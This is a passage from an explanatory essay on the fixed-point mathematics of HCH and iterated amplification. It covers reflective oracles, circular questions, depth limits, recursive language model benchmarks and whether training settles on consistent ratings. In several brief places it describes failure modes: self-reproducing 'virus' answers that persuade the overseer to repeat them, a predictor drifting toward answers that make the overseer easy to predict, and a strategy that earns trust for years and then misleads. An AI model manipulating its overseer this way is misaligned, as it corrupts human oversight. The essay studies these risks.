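Game theorists also use Kakutani's theorem to show that games have Nash equilibria, in which each player's strategy is a best response to everyone else's. In the regress, each question is like a separate player whose pay-off is Hugh's rating. The regress differs from an ordinary game, where the pay-off from a move doesn't depend on how often the same player would have made another move. Hugh can put the question he is rating back to Arthur, so the rating of "yes" can depend on how often Arthur says "yes". When Fallenstein and colleagues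 turned self-referring programs into a game, they dealt with this by adding players who stand in for copies of the original player, and further opponents whose pay-offs force each copy to use the original's odds.

If Arthur's choices varied continuously with the ratings, Brouwer's theorem would be enough to show that a consistent solution exists. Suppose its chance of saying "yes" is 1/(1 + e^(−d/T)), where d is the rating of "yes" minus the rating of "no", and a smaller T makes Arthur react more sharply to the difference. With the overseer who always rates "no" 0.25, the consistent chance of "yes" is about 0.68 for T = 0.1 and 0.74 for T = 0.01, and it approaches 0.75 as T shrinks. In this example, an approximate maximiser therefore has a solution close to a strict maximiser's, without our having to specify how it breaks ties.

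### Reflective oracles

*Reflective Oracles*, which Christiano wrote with Benja Fallenstein and Jessica Taylor, deals with the same difficulty for computer programs in general. Two programs that try to predict each other by running each other's code will never finish. In computing theory, an oracle is an imaginary device that a program can call for answers it couldn't compute. A reflective oracle can answer questions about programs that call that same oracle. An oracle that only reveals which ordinary programs halt doesn't solve the problem, because it can't in general predict programs that call it.

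A call to a reflective oracle consists of a program M and a probability p. The oracle returns 1 if M outputs 1 with probability greater than p, returns 0 if the probability is less than p, and may randomise if the two are exactly equal. Fallenstein and colleagues test this on a version of the liar paradox, a program that calls the oracle on itself with p = 0.5 and outputs the opposite of the answer. This is the contrary overseer again, and the oracle avoids contradiction in the same way, by returning 1 half the time. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, point out that every reflective oracle must return 1 with probability exactly 0.5 for this program.

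Fallenstein and colleagues also show that an agent can find the better of two actions with a single oracle call. Their agent maximises a utility between 0 and 1, but the calculation is the same with ratings, provided one can model Hugh as a program. In the bakery, Hugh would give 0.9 to asking the mill for an earlier price announcement and 0.3 to sending the contract as it is. Arthur calls the oracle with p = 0.5 on a program that outputs 1 with probability (0.9 − 0.3 + 1)/2 = 0.8. Since 0.8 is greater than 0.5, the oracle returns 1, and Arthur asks the mill. If the ratings were equal, the probability would be 0.5 and the oracle could return either 0 or 1. With more than two actions, Arthur compares the best so far with the next one.

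Their proof that reflective oracles exist uses an infinite-dimensional form of Kakutani's theorem and doesn't need a limit on calls. It assigns a value to every state a program can be in, and requires each value to agree only with the values one step later. If the next step is a coin flip, for instance, the value is the average of the values after heads and after tails. Even a program that never halts gets a value. For the earlier Hugh who calls until he hears a "yes" and then answers "no", the only consistent value for his chance of answering "yes" is 0. The oracle therefore treats him as answering "no", although he goes on calling forever and no Hugh ever gives that answer.

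The existence proof doesn't show how to build one of these oracles. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) partly fills this gap by proving that at least one reflective oracle is limit-computable, which means a program can produce a series of guesses that approach each of the oracle's probabilities, but nobody can tell how close the current guess is. No reflective oracle is computable in the ordinary sense. If one were, a program could compute the oracle's odds about its own output and then do the opposite with certainty, much like the Hugh who reads J's exact probabilities.

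Wyeth and colleagues extended the existence proof from two possible outputs to any finite number, which is necessary if Arthur has many possible replies. They find it hard to justify assuming that all the players in a game use the same oracle, since strangers have no obvious reason to break ties the same way. They think the assumption makes more sense for an agent predicting itself. The regress is much closer to self-prediction, because every helper is an instance of the same Arthur, with the same training.

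### Hugh with a bounded oracle

A full reflective oracle is far too powerful to model Hugh's helpers, because he could ask it for the output of any computation, however long. Some alignment researchers therefore model HCH, the scheme with perfect copies of Hugh, as a human with a *bounded* reflective oracle. For example, Hugh might have an hour, after which he passes whatever he couldn't do to his copies, with a limit on the total number of consultations below him. Conversely, copies of Hugh could run any program that uses such an oracle by consulting another copy wherever the program would call the oracle.

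Giving each call its own time limit doesn't bound the whole chain of calls. Suppose a program runs some long calculation for n steps and, if it hasn't finished, calls the oracle on itself with a much larger n. Each call respects its own limit, but the chain can finish any calculation that ever ends. *Resource-Limited Reflective Oracles*, a short post, considers this approach and proposes instead that the first call set a limit for every call below it. Only finitely many different calls are then possible, from which the post concludes that a consistent set of answers exists. A commenter didn't find the proof rigorous but expected it to go through. That seems reasonable, because Fallenstein and colleagues had already proved existence for any finite set of calls whose programs call the oracle only within that set and a bounded number of times.

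The comparison with HCH is inexact because a copy of Hugh gives one answer, which may depend on chance, whereas the oracle always correctly compares a probability with a threshold. The post *bounded oracle induction*, which builds a learning algorithm on such an oracle, uses this to test whether any setting of n yes-or-no switches satisfies a formula. A program tries one setting at random. If any setting works, the program succeeds with probability at least 1/2ⁿ, so a single call with the threshold p set to half that figure is enough to tell whether one does. With 20 switches, the oracle has to distinguish a chance of about one in a million from zero. Hugh couldn't do this by asking a few copies to try random settings. He would have to split the possibilities in half and have his copies split them again, up to 20 levels deep.

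Like the oracle, Arthur turns a tiny difference in ratings into a definite choice. The approval version therefore needs Kakutani's theorem, while J = R[J] needs only Brouwer's.

### From existence to an answer

Suppose Hugh is agreeable instead of contrary, and gives a 1 to whatever the consulted Arthur says and a 0 to the alternative. If Arthur says "yes" with probability p, the expected ratings are p for "yes" and 1 − p for "no". Arthur can then always say "yes", always say "no" or flip a fair coin, and each policy is consistent with the ratings it produces. Kakutani's theorem guarantees that a solution exists but doesn't select one. Reflective oracles don't select one either, since Fallenstein and colleagues prove that every Nash equilibrium of a game corresponds to some reflective oracle.

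Finding a solution is a separate problem. Fallenstein and colleagues note that any algorithm for finding Nash equilibria would work for a finite set of calls. But Christiano's table has a row for every file of up to a gigabyte, so the number of rows has about 2.4 billion digits. The designers can't write the table down, let alone solve for its entries. As Christiano points out, they can compute R[J] for any J they already have by giving Hugh a few days with it. This applies R once, and J = R[J] holds only if the result is the J they started with.

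A solution can also be wrong. Suppose Hugh firmly believes that October has 30 days. He counts back 90 days from 31 December and concludes that the last day for giving notice to the mill is 1 October. He rates that answer highest, so Arthur, predicting this, gives it and confirms the mistake for every Hugh who consults him. The ratings satisfy the equation exactly, but the correct date is 2 October.

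## When there is only one consistent answer

In the October example, Hugh's mistaken belief about the calendar determined the answer. If Hugh instead copies whatever rating Arthur reports, he adds nothing of his own that could determine it. The equation for the flour mill's contract is then R = R, which any rating satisfies, including 0.3 and 0.9. Those two ratings could lead Arthur to handle the contract differently, though neither is based on its clauses.

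### Answers that reproduce themselves

Christiano described a worse case for the equation J = R[J]. Suppose anyone who reads a text V will answer whatever question he is working on with V. If J always returns V, then Hugh consults J, reads V and writes V, so J is consistent. Christiano thought such an extreme case was unlikely, because Hugh can answer some questions directly and probably wouldn't reply to them with a complicated virus like V. He was more worried about weaker versions. If Hugh searches through huge numbers of possible answers, or his questions depend on each other in a circle, he may get answers with unexpected effects. Such answers could spread through related questions even if they didn't copy themselves exactly.

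In a comment on Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH*, cousin_it raised the same problem, using the example of a "universal answer" that brainwashes Hugh into returning it. cousin_it's other example is milder and perhaps harder to remove. HCH might be irrationally convinced that God exists but that nobody can communicate the proof. Every Hugh would then hear from his helpers that a proof exists, and wouldn't doubt them for failing to give it.

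Christiano agreed that HCH has "a class of solutions", even for a completely specified Hugh, unless the questions are well-founded. He replied that if one of the solutions is bad, somebody has to rule it out, and that he wouldn't count on a method finding the right one automatically.

Part of the danger is that finding a consistent answer can take much more work than Hugh does. Suppose he wants two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 181,429, and he asks J for a pair. If the pair is right he repeats it, and if it's wrong he writes down the next pair on a long list, going back to the start when he reaches the end. The only pair J can consistently give is 397 and 457, so Hugh gets the factors by doing one multiplication. The hero of Eliezer Yudkowsky's novel *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* tries this with notes from his future self. The note he gets says "DO NOT MESS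 WITH TIME", and it frightens him into copying it out and sending it back, which is also consistent.

Christiano hoped that Hugh could check his own reasoning carefully enough to remove errors faster than they arose. If Hugh could not, Christiano would restrict him to well-founded questions, so that no answer depended on itself, even indirectly.

### Questions that get smaller

Questions are well-founded if every chain of sub-questions ends after finitely many steps, and in that case J = R[J] has exactly one solution. Hugh answers the questions at the ends of the chains by himself, which determines J for those questions. That determines J for the questions that depend only on them, and so on up to the question he started with. V can appear only if some Hugh writes it without having read it.

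The same argument determines Arthur's replies in the approval version, except where ratings tie, and a fixed rule can break the ties. That rule led to a contradiction with the contrary overseer because he consulted Arthur on the very question he was rating, which can't happen when the questions are well-founded.

Hugh can work backwards from checkmate in chess, but this doesn't always leave only one consistent answer, because positions can repeat. Suppose both players can shuffle a rook back and forth, and any other move loses for whoever makes it. If Hugh judges each position by the positions that can follow it, every position in the shuffle has the same value as the next one. He could consistently label them all "White wins", "Black wins" or "draw", although the game is really a draw because neither player can force a win.

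Hugh can avoid this by including in the question the number of moves since the last capture or pawn move. The rules let a player claim a draw once each side has made fifty moves without either, and if Hugh treats such positions as drawn, every chain ends. Christiano thought this sort of precaution wouldn't be hard, though Hugh now has to answer up to a hundred versions of the same position.

*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) handles repetition differently in solving Go on a 4×4 board. Its program scores finished games and works backwards, marking every position from which a player can force a win or cannot avoid a loss. It calls every other position a draw. The program would correctly call the rook shuffle a draw, because working backwards would never mark it as a win or a loss. In effect, the program picks the consistent solution in which every answer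 other than "draw" has a finite proof.

They then trained a small model to reproduce the proofs for won and lost positions, opening a fresh context for each position it considered. It fully reproduced 38.5% of proofs longer than those in its training, compared with 1.0% for a model that wrote the whole search as one sequence. In their definition of a model that opens fresh contexts, a call that never returns leaves the answer undefined. The Hugh who passes every question on unchanged therefore has no answer under this definition, even though the equation allows any answer.

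Outside games, it's often unclear which of two questions is smaller. In an example from the debate about HCH, a Hugh asked about malaria vaccines asks a helper about anti-malarial drugs, and a Hugh asked about anti-malarial drugs asks a helper about malaria vaccines. Both steps could be sensible, because the value of a new vaccine depends partly on how good the drugs are, and vice versa.

Vaniver suggested passing down a record of the open questions, which would let Hugh notice the loop. He would still have to cut it somewhere, perhaps by judging the drugs as if there were no vaccine, and that can change the answer. In the earlier equations, x = y/2 + 1 and y = x/2 + 1, cutting the loop by assuming y = 0 gives x = 1, but the consistent value is 2.

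### Stopping after a set number of levels

Designers can make any set of questions well-founded by limiting the depth. Let R₀ be the ratings Hugh gives without help. At depth d, he consults an Arthur that works from the ratings one level down:

R_d(a) = H(a, Arthur[R_{d−1}]).

Each line depends only on the line before it, so there is one set of ratings for each depth, apart from ties. This holds for every overseer, but the ratings may still be useless. If the contrary overseer prefers "yes" when he works alone, he rates "no" higher at depth 1, "yes" higher at depth 2, and keeps alternating as the depth increases. The Hugh who copies Arthur's number returns whatever number he gave at the bottom. In the rook shuffle, if the Hugh at the bottom guesses "White wins" whenever he is unsure, the answer is "White wins" at every depth. When there are several solutions, whoever specifies the bottom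 level chooses which one the limit gives.

*λ_A* (2026) builds this kind of limit into a formal language for describing AI agents. A function may call itself up to n times, after which it returns its latest input unchanged. The paper proves that the function stops if every call to a model or tool stops, and that it costs at most n times as much as the most expensive call. With n = 20 and a model that costs $0.01 per call, the total is at most $0.20.

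The total work stays this small because each step makes at most one call. If an overseer consults several helpers, the calls form a tree. Suppose each Hugh consults three helpers. If the helpers are copies of Hugh, a question at depth d takes one evaluation by the top Hugh plus three complete trees of depth d − 1. If the helpers are like Arthur, a Hugh also has to rate their candidate replies. When each helper chooses between two replies, every consultation needs two ratings, and each rating comes from a Hugh who consults three helpers of his own, so the top Hugh has six trees below him instead of three.

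| Depth | Evaluations if helpers are copies of Hugh | Evaluations if each helper has two replies rated |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 7 |
| 2 | 13 | 43 |
| 3 | 40 | 259 |
| 10 | 88,573 | 72,559,411 |

A real Arthur would choose among far more than two replies, which would make the tree larger still.

It's hard to say how much a tree of people could do, even if it were funded. cousin_it asked Christiano for the hardest problem that a ten-level tree could solve if each person had one day and ten queries. Such a tree would do about 1.1 billion days of work, or three million years. Christiano guessed that this was roughly enough to get from no calculus to general relativity, if the workers could also pass pointers to each other's text. He added that it was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic. cousin_it replied that one day isn't enough for anyone to become fluent in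 calculus.

A limit on the total number of consultations lets Hugh use them where he needs them. Suppose he has 39, and each consultation uses one and gives the helper a share of the rest. He can build the full three-level tree in the table, or one chain 39 levels deep. Every helper has fewer consultations available than the person who consulted it had, so the chains end and the answers are again unique apart from ties.

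In theory, limiting the depth also limits which problems can be solved. Yang and colleagues studied models that can process only a polynomial amount of text at once, relative to the size of the problem. With a constant number of levels, such models can solve the problems that an ordinary computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. With unlimited depth, they can solve every problem that a computer can solve in exponential time, which most computer scientists believe is a larger class. The construction may need exponentially many levels, so nobody could run it on a large problem, but the 2014 proposal doesn't require anyone to run its levels.

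### Relying on Arthur only so far

Circular questions can also have a single answer without any cut or limit. Suppose Hugh's own evidence supports a rating of e for the contract. He asks Arthur for the rating, hears r, and settles on

(1 − c)e + cr,

where c, between 0 and 1, is how much he relies on Arthur. Arthur's report is consistent if r = (1 − c)e + cr, which simplifies to (1 − c)r = (1 − c)e. For any c below 1, the only solution is r = e. At c = 1 both sides are zero whatever r is, and Hugh is the copier again.

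Repeated consultation leads to this solution from any starting point, but slowly if c is high. Suppose e = 0.8, c = 0.9, and Arthur starts by reporting 0. Hugh's first rating is 0.08. If Arthur then reports Hugh's latest rating each time, Hugh's second rating is 0.152, his tenth is about 0.52, and his fiftieth is about 0.80. Each round closes only 10% of the remaining gap. With c = 0.99, his fiftieth rating would be only about 0.32.

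Arthur's help is worthless here, since Hugh ends up with the rating his own evidence gave him. It could be worth something if the helpers had evidence about different questions. Let one Hugh rate a proposal for a vaccine trial, with evidence that supports 0.8, and let another rate a proposal for a drug trial, with evidence that supports 0.2. If each puts a weight of 0.9 on the other's rating, the only consistent ratings are about 0.52 for the vaccine and 0.48 for the drug. So the malaria loop can go round forever and still have one answer. (It may not be a sensible answer. Good evidence for a vaccine could easily be a reason to rate the drug trial lower.)

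Hugh's rule is what mathematicians call a contraction. If none of Arthur's reports changes by more than some amount, none of Hugh's ratings changes by more than c times that amount, where c is below 1. Such a rule can't have two different solutions. If the largest difference between two solutions were D, applying the rule to both would reduce it to at most cD. But the rule leaves solutions unchanged, so the difference would still be D, which is possible only if D is zero. The limit of 1 applies to Hugh's total reliance on the reports. If he uses three reports and each can move his rating by 0.4 times its own change, the total is 1.2, and this argument no longer guarantees a single solution.

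Reliance on a number is easier to limit than reliance on a text. Hugh can't decide to be only 90% persuaded by an essay, and V is by definition a text that persuades completely. Designers could instead limit his reliance by making him work alone on a random tenth of all questions. If he consults J once whenever he's allowed to, the chain contains ten Hughs on average and is certain to end with one who has read nothing from J. V is then a consistent answer only if an unaided Hugh would write it. If he consults J three times whenever he's allowed to, he would have to work alone at least two-thirds of the time. Otherwise each Hugh has more than one helper on average, and the tree of consultations may never end.

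The guarantee also depends on Arthur *reporting* a rating. An approval-directed Arthur picks the reply with the highest rating, and its choice can flip when the ratings barely change. Suppose Hugh would rate "yes" 0.55 and "no" 0.45 on his own evidence. He weights these ratings at 0.8 and Arthur's choice at 0.2, counting the chosen reply as 1 and the other as 0.

If Arthur says "yes", Hugh rates "yes" 0.64 and "no" 0.36, so "yes" was the right choice. If Arthur says "no", Hugh rates "yes" 0.44 and "no" 0.56, so "no" was the right choice. Both are solutions, even though Hugh relies on Arthur for only a fifth of his rating. In a third solution, Arthur says "yes" 30% of the time.

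Hugh's own evidence can prevent this if it's clear enough. In the bakery example, he would give 0.9 to asking the mill for an earlier announcement and 0.3 to sending the contract. With the same reliance of 0.2, Arthur's backing would raise the contract only to 0.44, while asking the mill would still get 0.72. But Hugh has most reason to consult Arthur when his own evidence is nearly balanced, which is also when a second solution is most likely to appear.

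A single solution is easier to guarantee when Arthur chooses less sharply. Under the smooth rule from the existence argument, Arthur says "yes" with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d/T)), where d is the rating of "yes" minus the rating of "no". This probability changes by at most 1/(4T) for each unit of change in d, and in the present example d changes by 2c for each unit of change in the probability. The loop is therefore a contraction if 2c/(4T) is below 1, so exactly one solution is guaranteed when Hugh's reliance, c, is less than 2T. That limit is 0.2 for T = 0.1, and 0.02 for T = 0.01, where Arthur is much closer to always picking the top-rated reply.

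### Models that call themselves

Engineers have started to build language models that consult themselves, and their experiments give some idea of how much extra levels help in practice. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, store a long prompt as a variable in a programming environment. The model sees only a short description of the prompt and writes code to look at pieces of the text, and the code can call a model on those pieces. At a maximum depth of 1 the called models only answer, while at greater depths they can write code and make calls themselves. The closest match in theory is HCH with a depth limit and a language model in Hugh's place, because nobody rates the replies and the calls are real rather than predicted.

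Zhang and colleagues tested depths from 0 to 3. At depth 0, the model can write code but can't call another model. CodeQA has questions about large collections of code, and BrowseComp-Plus has questions whose answers are spread over several of 1,000 documents. OOLONG requires the model to classify nearly every line of a long text and combine the results, and OOLONG-Pairs requires it to do this for pairs of entries. The scores are out of 100.

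| Model and task | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, CodeQA | 58.0 | 62.0 | 66.0 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5, BrowseComp-Plus | 88.0 | 91.3 | 92.0 | 92.0 |
| GPT-5, OOLONG | 36.0 | 56.0 | 56.5 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5, OOLONG-Pairs | 43.9 | 58.0 | 65.5 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder, CodeQA | 66.0 | 56.0 | 54.0 | 44.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder, BrowseComp-Plus | 46.0 | 44.7 | 68.0 | 68.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder, OOLONG | 43.5 | 48.0 | 26.0 | 32.0 |
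| Qwen3-Coder, OOLONG-Pairs | 17.3 | 23.1 | 19.0 | 21.1 |

GPT-5, which used the smaller GPT-5-mini for its calls, gained most from depth on the task that required the most comparisons. Qwen3-Coder often got worse with depth. According to Zhang and colleagues, it makes many syntax errors, and letting the models it calls write code too spreads the errors to them. Some of the differences are small for tests of this size. OOLONG has 50 questions and OOLONG-Pairs only 20, so GPT-5's rise from 56 to 58 on OOLONG amounts to about one question.

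Costs didn't grow as they do in the table of evaluations, because a maximum depth permits further calls without requiring them. GPT-5's average cost on OOLONG-Pairs was $0.33 at depths 1 and 2 and $0.39 at depth 3. Qwen3-Coder's average cost on CodeQA rose from $0.18 without calls to $0.92 at depth 1 and $1.88 at depth 2, while its scores fell. Some runs cost far more than the average. GPT-5 averaged $1.10 per question on OOLONG at depth 2, with a standard deviation of $3.25.

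How the model splits a question may matter more than how many levels of calls it can make. On a set of long reasoning problems, GPT-5.2 scored 38.7% by itself, 50.6% with one level of calls, and 65.6% when the prompt also contained hints on how to break up the problems. Without the hints, its score on the mathematics problems fell from 26.0% to 5.6%.

In *Think, But Don't Overthink*, Wang (2026) repeated part of the work with DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2, and never got a better score at depth 2 than at depth 1. When DeepSeek had to find one item in a long text, it scored 100% by itself, 85% at depth 1 and 70% at depth 2. Its average time rose from 3.6 seconds to 89.3 and then 344.5. In one case, the model had to find the "magic numbers" in the text, but it listed the magic numbers of nuclear physics instead.

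These are single runs of 20 questions, so the drop from 85% to 70% is three questions. The increase in time is too large to be chance, though running the calls in parallel might reduce it. Wang's most striking result in favour of recursion, DeepSeek's rise from 0% to 42.1% on OOLONG with one level of calls, is also weaker than it looks. In notes on an early 0% run, Wang wrote that the unaided model had found the answers but lost the marks by writing long explanations instead of using the required format.

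Roy, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *The Y-Combinator for LLMs*, took away the model's choice of when to call itself. A fixed program splits the text into k parts, splits those again until each is short enough, gives the final pieces to the model and combines its answers. Each piece is smaller than the one it came from, so the questions are well-founded and the process always ends. With d rounds of splitting, the program makes k^d + 1 calls to the model, including one at the start to identify the type of task. For example, a text four times the permitted length is halved twice and takes five calls.

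This beat free recursion in 29 of 36 comparisons across nine models and four tasks, and took as little as a quarter of the time. But the program has only a short list of ways to split a problem and combine the results. They suit a search through a long document, where half the text is clearly a smaller problem, but they wouldn't help Hugh decide whether to start with the vaccines or the drugs.

Christiano's equation also treats J as a function of the question alone, so the answer shouldn't depend on who asked or what else they had written. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, tested whether a model learns better when it can't see such context. They trained one model to solve each sub-task in a fresh context and another to read everything written so far. Given enough data, both did well on problems like those in their training. On somewhat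 longer problems, the second model's accuracy fell sharply, while the first stayed accurate on much longer ones. The model that read everything could learn shortcuts, such as copying a number from an earlier step because it had happened to equal the final answer in training. A model that sees only its own sub-task can't copy that number, which is a point in favour of Christiano's choice to start a new instance of Arthur for every consultation.

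## Whether training reaches the defined ratings

A real Arthur relies on a model that predicts Hugh's ratings. Hugh rates only a random sample of proposals, with help from the current Arthur, and the model learns from those ratings.

Each real rating involves one Hugh and the few instances of Arthur he talks to, whose replies come straight from the model. Deeper levels of the regress can affect Hugh's rating only through earlier training. For example, Arthur might learn in January to count back 90 days. Hugh could then use Arthur's help to judge replies about clause 2 in February, and about the whole contract with the flour mill in March.

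### What a sample of ratings can correct

Suppose Hugh reviews 1% of Arthur's proposals, chosen at random, and Arthur keeps making the same mistake. After 69 proposals containing the mistake, there is an even chance that Hugh has reviewed at least one of them, and after about 300 the chance is 95%. This may be soon enough if Arthur is ordering too much flour, but not if a single mistake would ruin the bakery.

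Sampling also corrects overestimates more readily than underestimates. If the model predicts 0.95 for sending the contract, Arthur proposes it, Hugh eventually rates it 0.3, and the model learns from that rating. But suppose the model predicts 0.2 for asking the mill for an earlier price announcement, which Hugh would rate 0.9. Arthur never proposes it, so Hugh never corrects the prediction. Designers can avoid this by sometimes asking Hugh to rate actions that Arthur would not have chosen.

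Ratings also go out of date. A rating from January records what Hugh thought when his helpers were bad at dates, and he might rate the same contract differently in June. A model trained on ratings from both months learns something in between, but using only the June ratings leaves fewer examples to train on.

### Christiano's procedure with a predictor

On Arbital, Christiano described a procedure for training J, the function that gives Hugh's considered judgment. It uses an idealised program, Predict, which predicts the next observation in a sequence very well and can make reasonable predictions about itself. The system keeps a log L, in which each question is followed by Hugh's answer. To answer a question Q, it predicts what would come next if Q were added to the log, so J(Q) = Predict(L + Q).

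When someone asks a question Q₀, the system makes this one prediction 99% of the time and does nothing else. The other 1% of the time, it goes through four steps:

1. It computes J(Q₀).
2. It generates a random question Q.
3. Hugh spends a few days on Q, calling J whenever he likes, and writes his answer, R[J](Q).
4. The system adds Q and Hugh's answer to the log.

The log doesn't change while Hugh is working, so each of his calls to J takes only one prediction.

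Suppose Predict is always right. The answer that follows Q in the log is the one Hugh wrote with J's help, so the correct prediction is R[J](Q). J(Q) is defined as the prediction, so J(Q) = R[J](Q), which is the equation for considered judgment.

The argument works because Hugh calls the same J that predicts him, with the same log, so Predict must account for its own effect on Hugh. An ordinary model learns from what Hugh said when an *earlier* version helped him, so it is always at least one round behind.

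When several answers are consistent, perfect accuracy doesn't determine which one the predictor gives, because giving any of them makes it true. A real predictor trained for accuracy might even become more likely to give answers that make Hugh easy to predict, whether or not they help him.

### Questions that somebody would ask

Christiano found that this procedure can fail if Predict makes mistakes. The questions Hugh answers in training are random files, and almost all of them are meaningless. Predict could get 99.999% of random questions right and still be wrong about every question that makes sense, and few of those errors would appear in the log.

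Hugh's own behaviour is another problem. J(Q) predicts what he would write if Q had come up at random. If he flipped 100,000 coins and they spelled out a sensible question about scientific method, he might reasonably conclude that something strange was going on. Christiano hoped that Hugh would still behave sensibly, but thought this was hard to predict and essentially impossible to test.

He fixes this by making Predict learn which questions J gets, as well as how Hugh answers them. In the log, a 0 marks a question followed by Hugh's answer, and a 1 marks a question that J has had to answer, recorded without an answer.

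In each round of training, Predict now uses the marker 1 to produce a plausible question Q, and Hugh answers it with J's help. The system also picks Q* at random from the questions J handled during the round, which are Q₀ and whatever Hugh asked while working on Q. It then flips a coin. On heads it adds a 0, Q and Hugh's answer to the log, and on tails it adds a 1 and Q*. If Predict predicts well, Hugh's training questions have the same distribution as the questions J gets in use, including Hugh's sub-questions.

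To see how this would divide Hugh's attention, suppose outside questions are at level 0 and Hugh asks three sub-questions about each question until level 3, where he needs no help. Once the distribution settles, the shares are as follows.

| Level | Questions in a full tree | Share of the full tree | Share of Hugh's training questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.5% | 37% |
| 1 | 3 | 7.5% | 27% |
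| 2 | 9 | 22.5% | 21% |
| 3 | 27 | 67.5% | 15% |

The small questions at the bottom don't crowd out the contract at the top. But if the levels were endless, each would get three-quarters as many of Hugh's training questions as the level above it. Level 10 would get about 1.4% of them, although a full tree has 59,049 questions at that level. A question that comes up one time in a million would also have almost no effect on training, however much depended on the answer.

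### Whether retraining settles

Suppose engineers retrain Arthur in rounds, and each new version learns perfectly from the ratings Hugh gave with the previous version's help. The ratings converge if the questions are well-founded, because each round fixes one more level of answers. They also converge if Hugh limits how much Arthur's reports can change Hugh's ratings.

With the contrary overseer, training never reaches the defined ratings. Each new Arthur gives the reply that Hugh rated higher in the last round, and Hugh then reverses his ratings. Successive versions of Arthur therefore alternate between "yes" and "no" and never arrive at the fair coin.

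In the debate about HCH, one contributor pointed out more generally that if there are finitely many policies and each determines the next, some policy must eventually recur, and the sequence repeats from then on. Training that has settled is a cycle of length one, and the contrary overseer's cycle has length two. The first repeat may take a long time, since even 20 yes-or-no questions allow 1,048,576 deterministic policies. Real training also involves chance, so it may drift among several policies without repeating exactly.

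The same contributor suggested training each version on a random mix of several earlier ones, and thought, without proof, that this would converge to a stable distribution. The mix helps with the contrary overseer. If he consults an earlier Arthur chosen at random, and half of them said "yes", he gives both replies 0.5 on average. Each Arthur may still have a fixed answer, but the collection behaves like the fair coin.

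Mixing doesn't work for every overseer. Suppose the possible replies are A, B and C, arranged in a circle. Hugh hears one of them from Arthur and gives it 0.9, gives the next reply in the circle 1, and gives the third 0. The only consistent policy is to choose each reply a third of the time. Let the first Arthur say A, and let each new Arthur pick the reply with the highest average rating when Hugh consults all the earlier versions equally often. The new Arthurs say B for about 10 rounds, then C for about 100, then A for about 900. Each run is roughly nine times as long as the one before, so the latest reply always comes to make up most of the mix, and the shares never settle at a third.

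Mixing can also slow down training that would have settled without it. Suppose Hugh's own evidence supports 0.8, and he puts a weight of 0.9 on Arthur's report. If Arthur starts by reporting 0 and then always reports Hugh's latest rating, the gap between its report and 0.8 halves in seven rounds. If Arthur instead reports the average of all Hugh's ratings so far, halving the gap takes more than 500 rounds.

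### Whether later opinions deserve more trust

Even if the ratings settle, they may not be better than the ones Hugh started with. Logical induction, a theory of how to assign probabilities to claims before anyone can work out whether they are true, has a result about improvement, but HCH does not.

A logical inductor works like a betting market. Each trader is a strategy for answering questions, and the prices serve as probabilities. Traders whose bets turn out well gain influence over the prices. No trader with limited computing power may be able to exploit the market without limit. A logical inductor therefore provably trusts its future opinions more than its present ones. Roughly, if it learned that it would later give some claim a probability above 0.8, it would already treat the claim as at least 80% likely.

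HCH describes one person at one moment. If Hugh consults HCH, the result is HCH again, so there is no later and better version for him to trust. Engineers could approach HCH one level at a time, but no one has proved that Hugh should trust the seventh level more than the sixth, and the contrary overseer is a counterexample to any such theorem about every Hugh. A theorem would need an assumption about Hugh, perhaps that he eventually notices and corrects any inconsistency that a feasible program could exploit. It is not known whether that would be enough.

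Logical induction's theorem relies on trial and error, which is a disadvantage if some errors do great harm. A harmful strategy could answer well for years, gain influence, and then mislead everyone on an important question. The market would reduce its influence only after the damage was done. In HCH, Hugh decides what counts as a good answer, and he might refuse to use such a strategy from the start. But he would have to recognise it, and no theorem guarantees that either.

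### The 2018 experiment

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) reported the first experimental test of iterated amplification, using the imitative version. An expert H answers questions by splitting them into parts and putting the parts to copies of an agent X, and X learns to give H's answers. At first X answers at random, so it can learn to answer only the questions that H can answer without it.

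To save H's time, the researchers trained another model to imitate how H splits questions and combines answers. This model, working with X, produced most of X's training examples. It had to keep learning because X's replies changed as X improved.

The experimenters tried the method on five small computing problems. They used a short program as H instead of a person, and counted how often they had to call it.

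| Task | What X had to answer | Calls to H |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where an item ends up after repeating the same shuffle up to 63 times | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | The value of a variable defined in terms of other variables | 6,000 |
| Union find | The label attached to the group that a point belongs to | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | The distance between two points in a network | 24,000 |
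| Wildcard search | The sum of all the values that match a pattern | 10,000 |

To find where an item ends up after 40 shuffles, for example, H asks X where it ends up after 20, and then where an item starting from that place ends up after another 20. The questions eventually reduce to single shuffles, for which H gets the correct answer directly instead of asking X.

X learned all five tasks almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers. That model needed tens of millions of correct answers, whereas iterated amplification needed only the calls to H in the table. Iterated amplification used about twice as much computation per question because it had to work out its own training answers.

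Small errors could have built up from level to level. Suppose X is 99% accurate at the bottom, H needs two correct replies at each level, and X gets another 1% wrong when it learns from the result. Five levels up, X would be about 53% accurate. In the experiment, X was always less accurate than the assisted system it was imitating, but the errors didn't compound this badly, probably in part because X was free to learn a general method instead of copying H's steps.

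Christiano and colleagues also used a form of mixing. The assisted system consulted an average of X's versions from about the last 1,000 batches of training, instead of the latest X. Early experiments suggested that this made training more stable, and it didn't slow learning much.

The shortest-path task shows that training can succeed even when a question refers to itself. H answers "What is the first step from x to y?" partly by asking X the same question. H may then compare X's suggestion with a random neighbour of x and keep whichever X reports is closer to y. A bad first step can't persist, because H eventually compares it with a better one.

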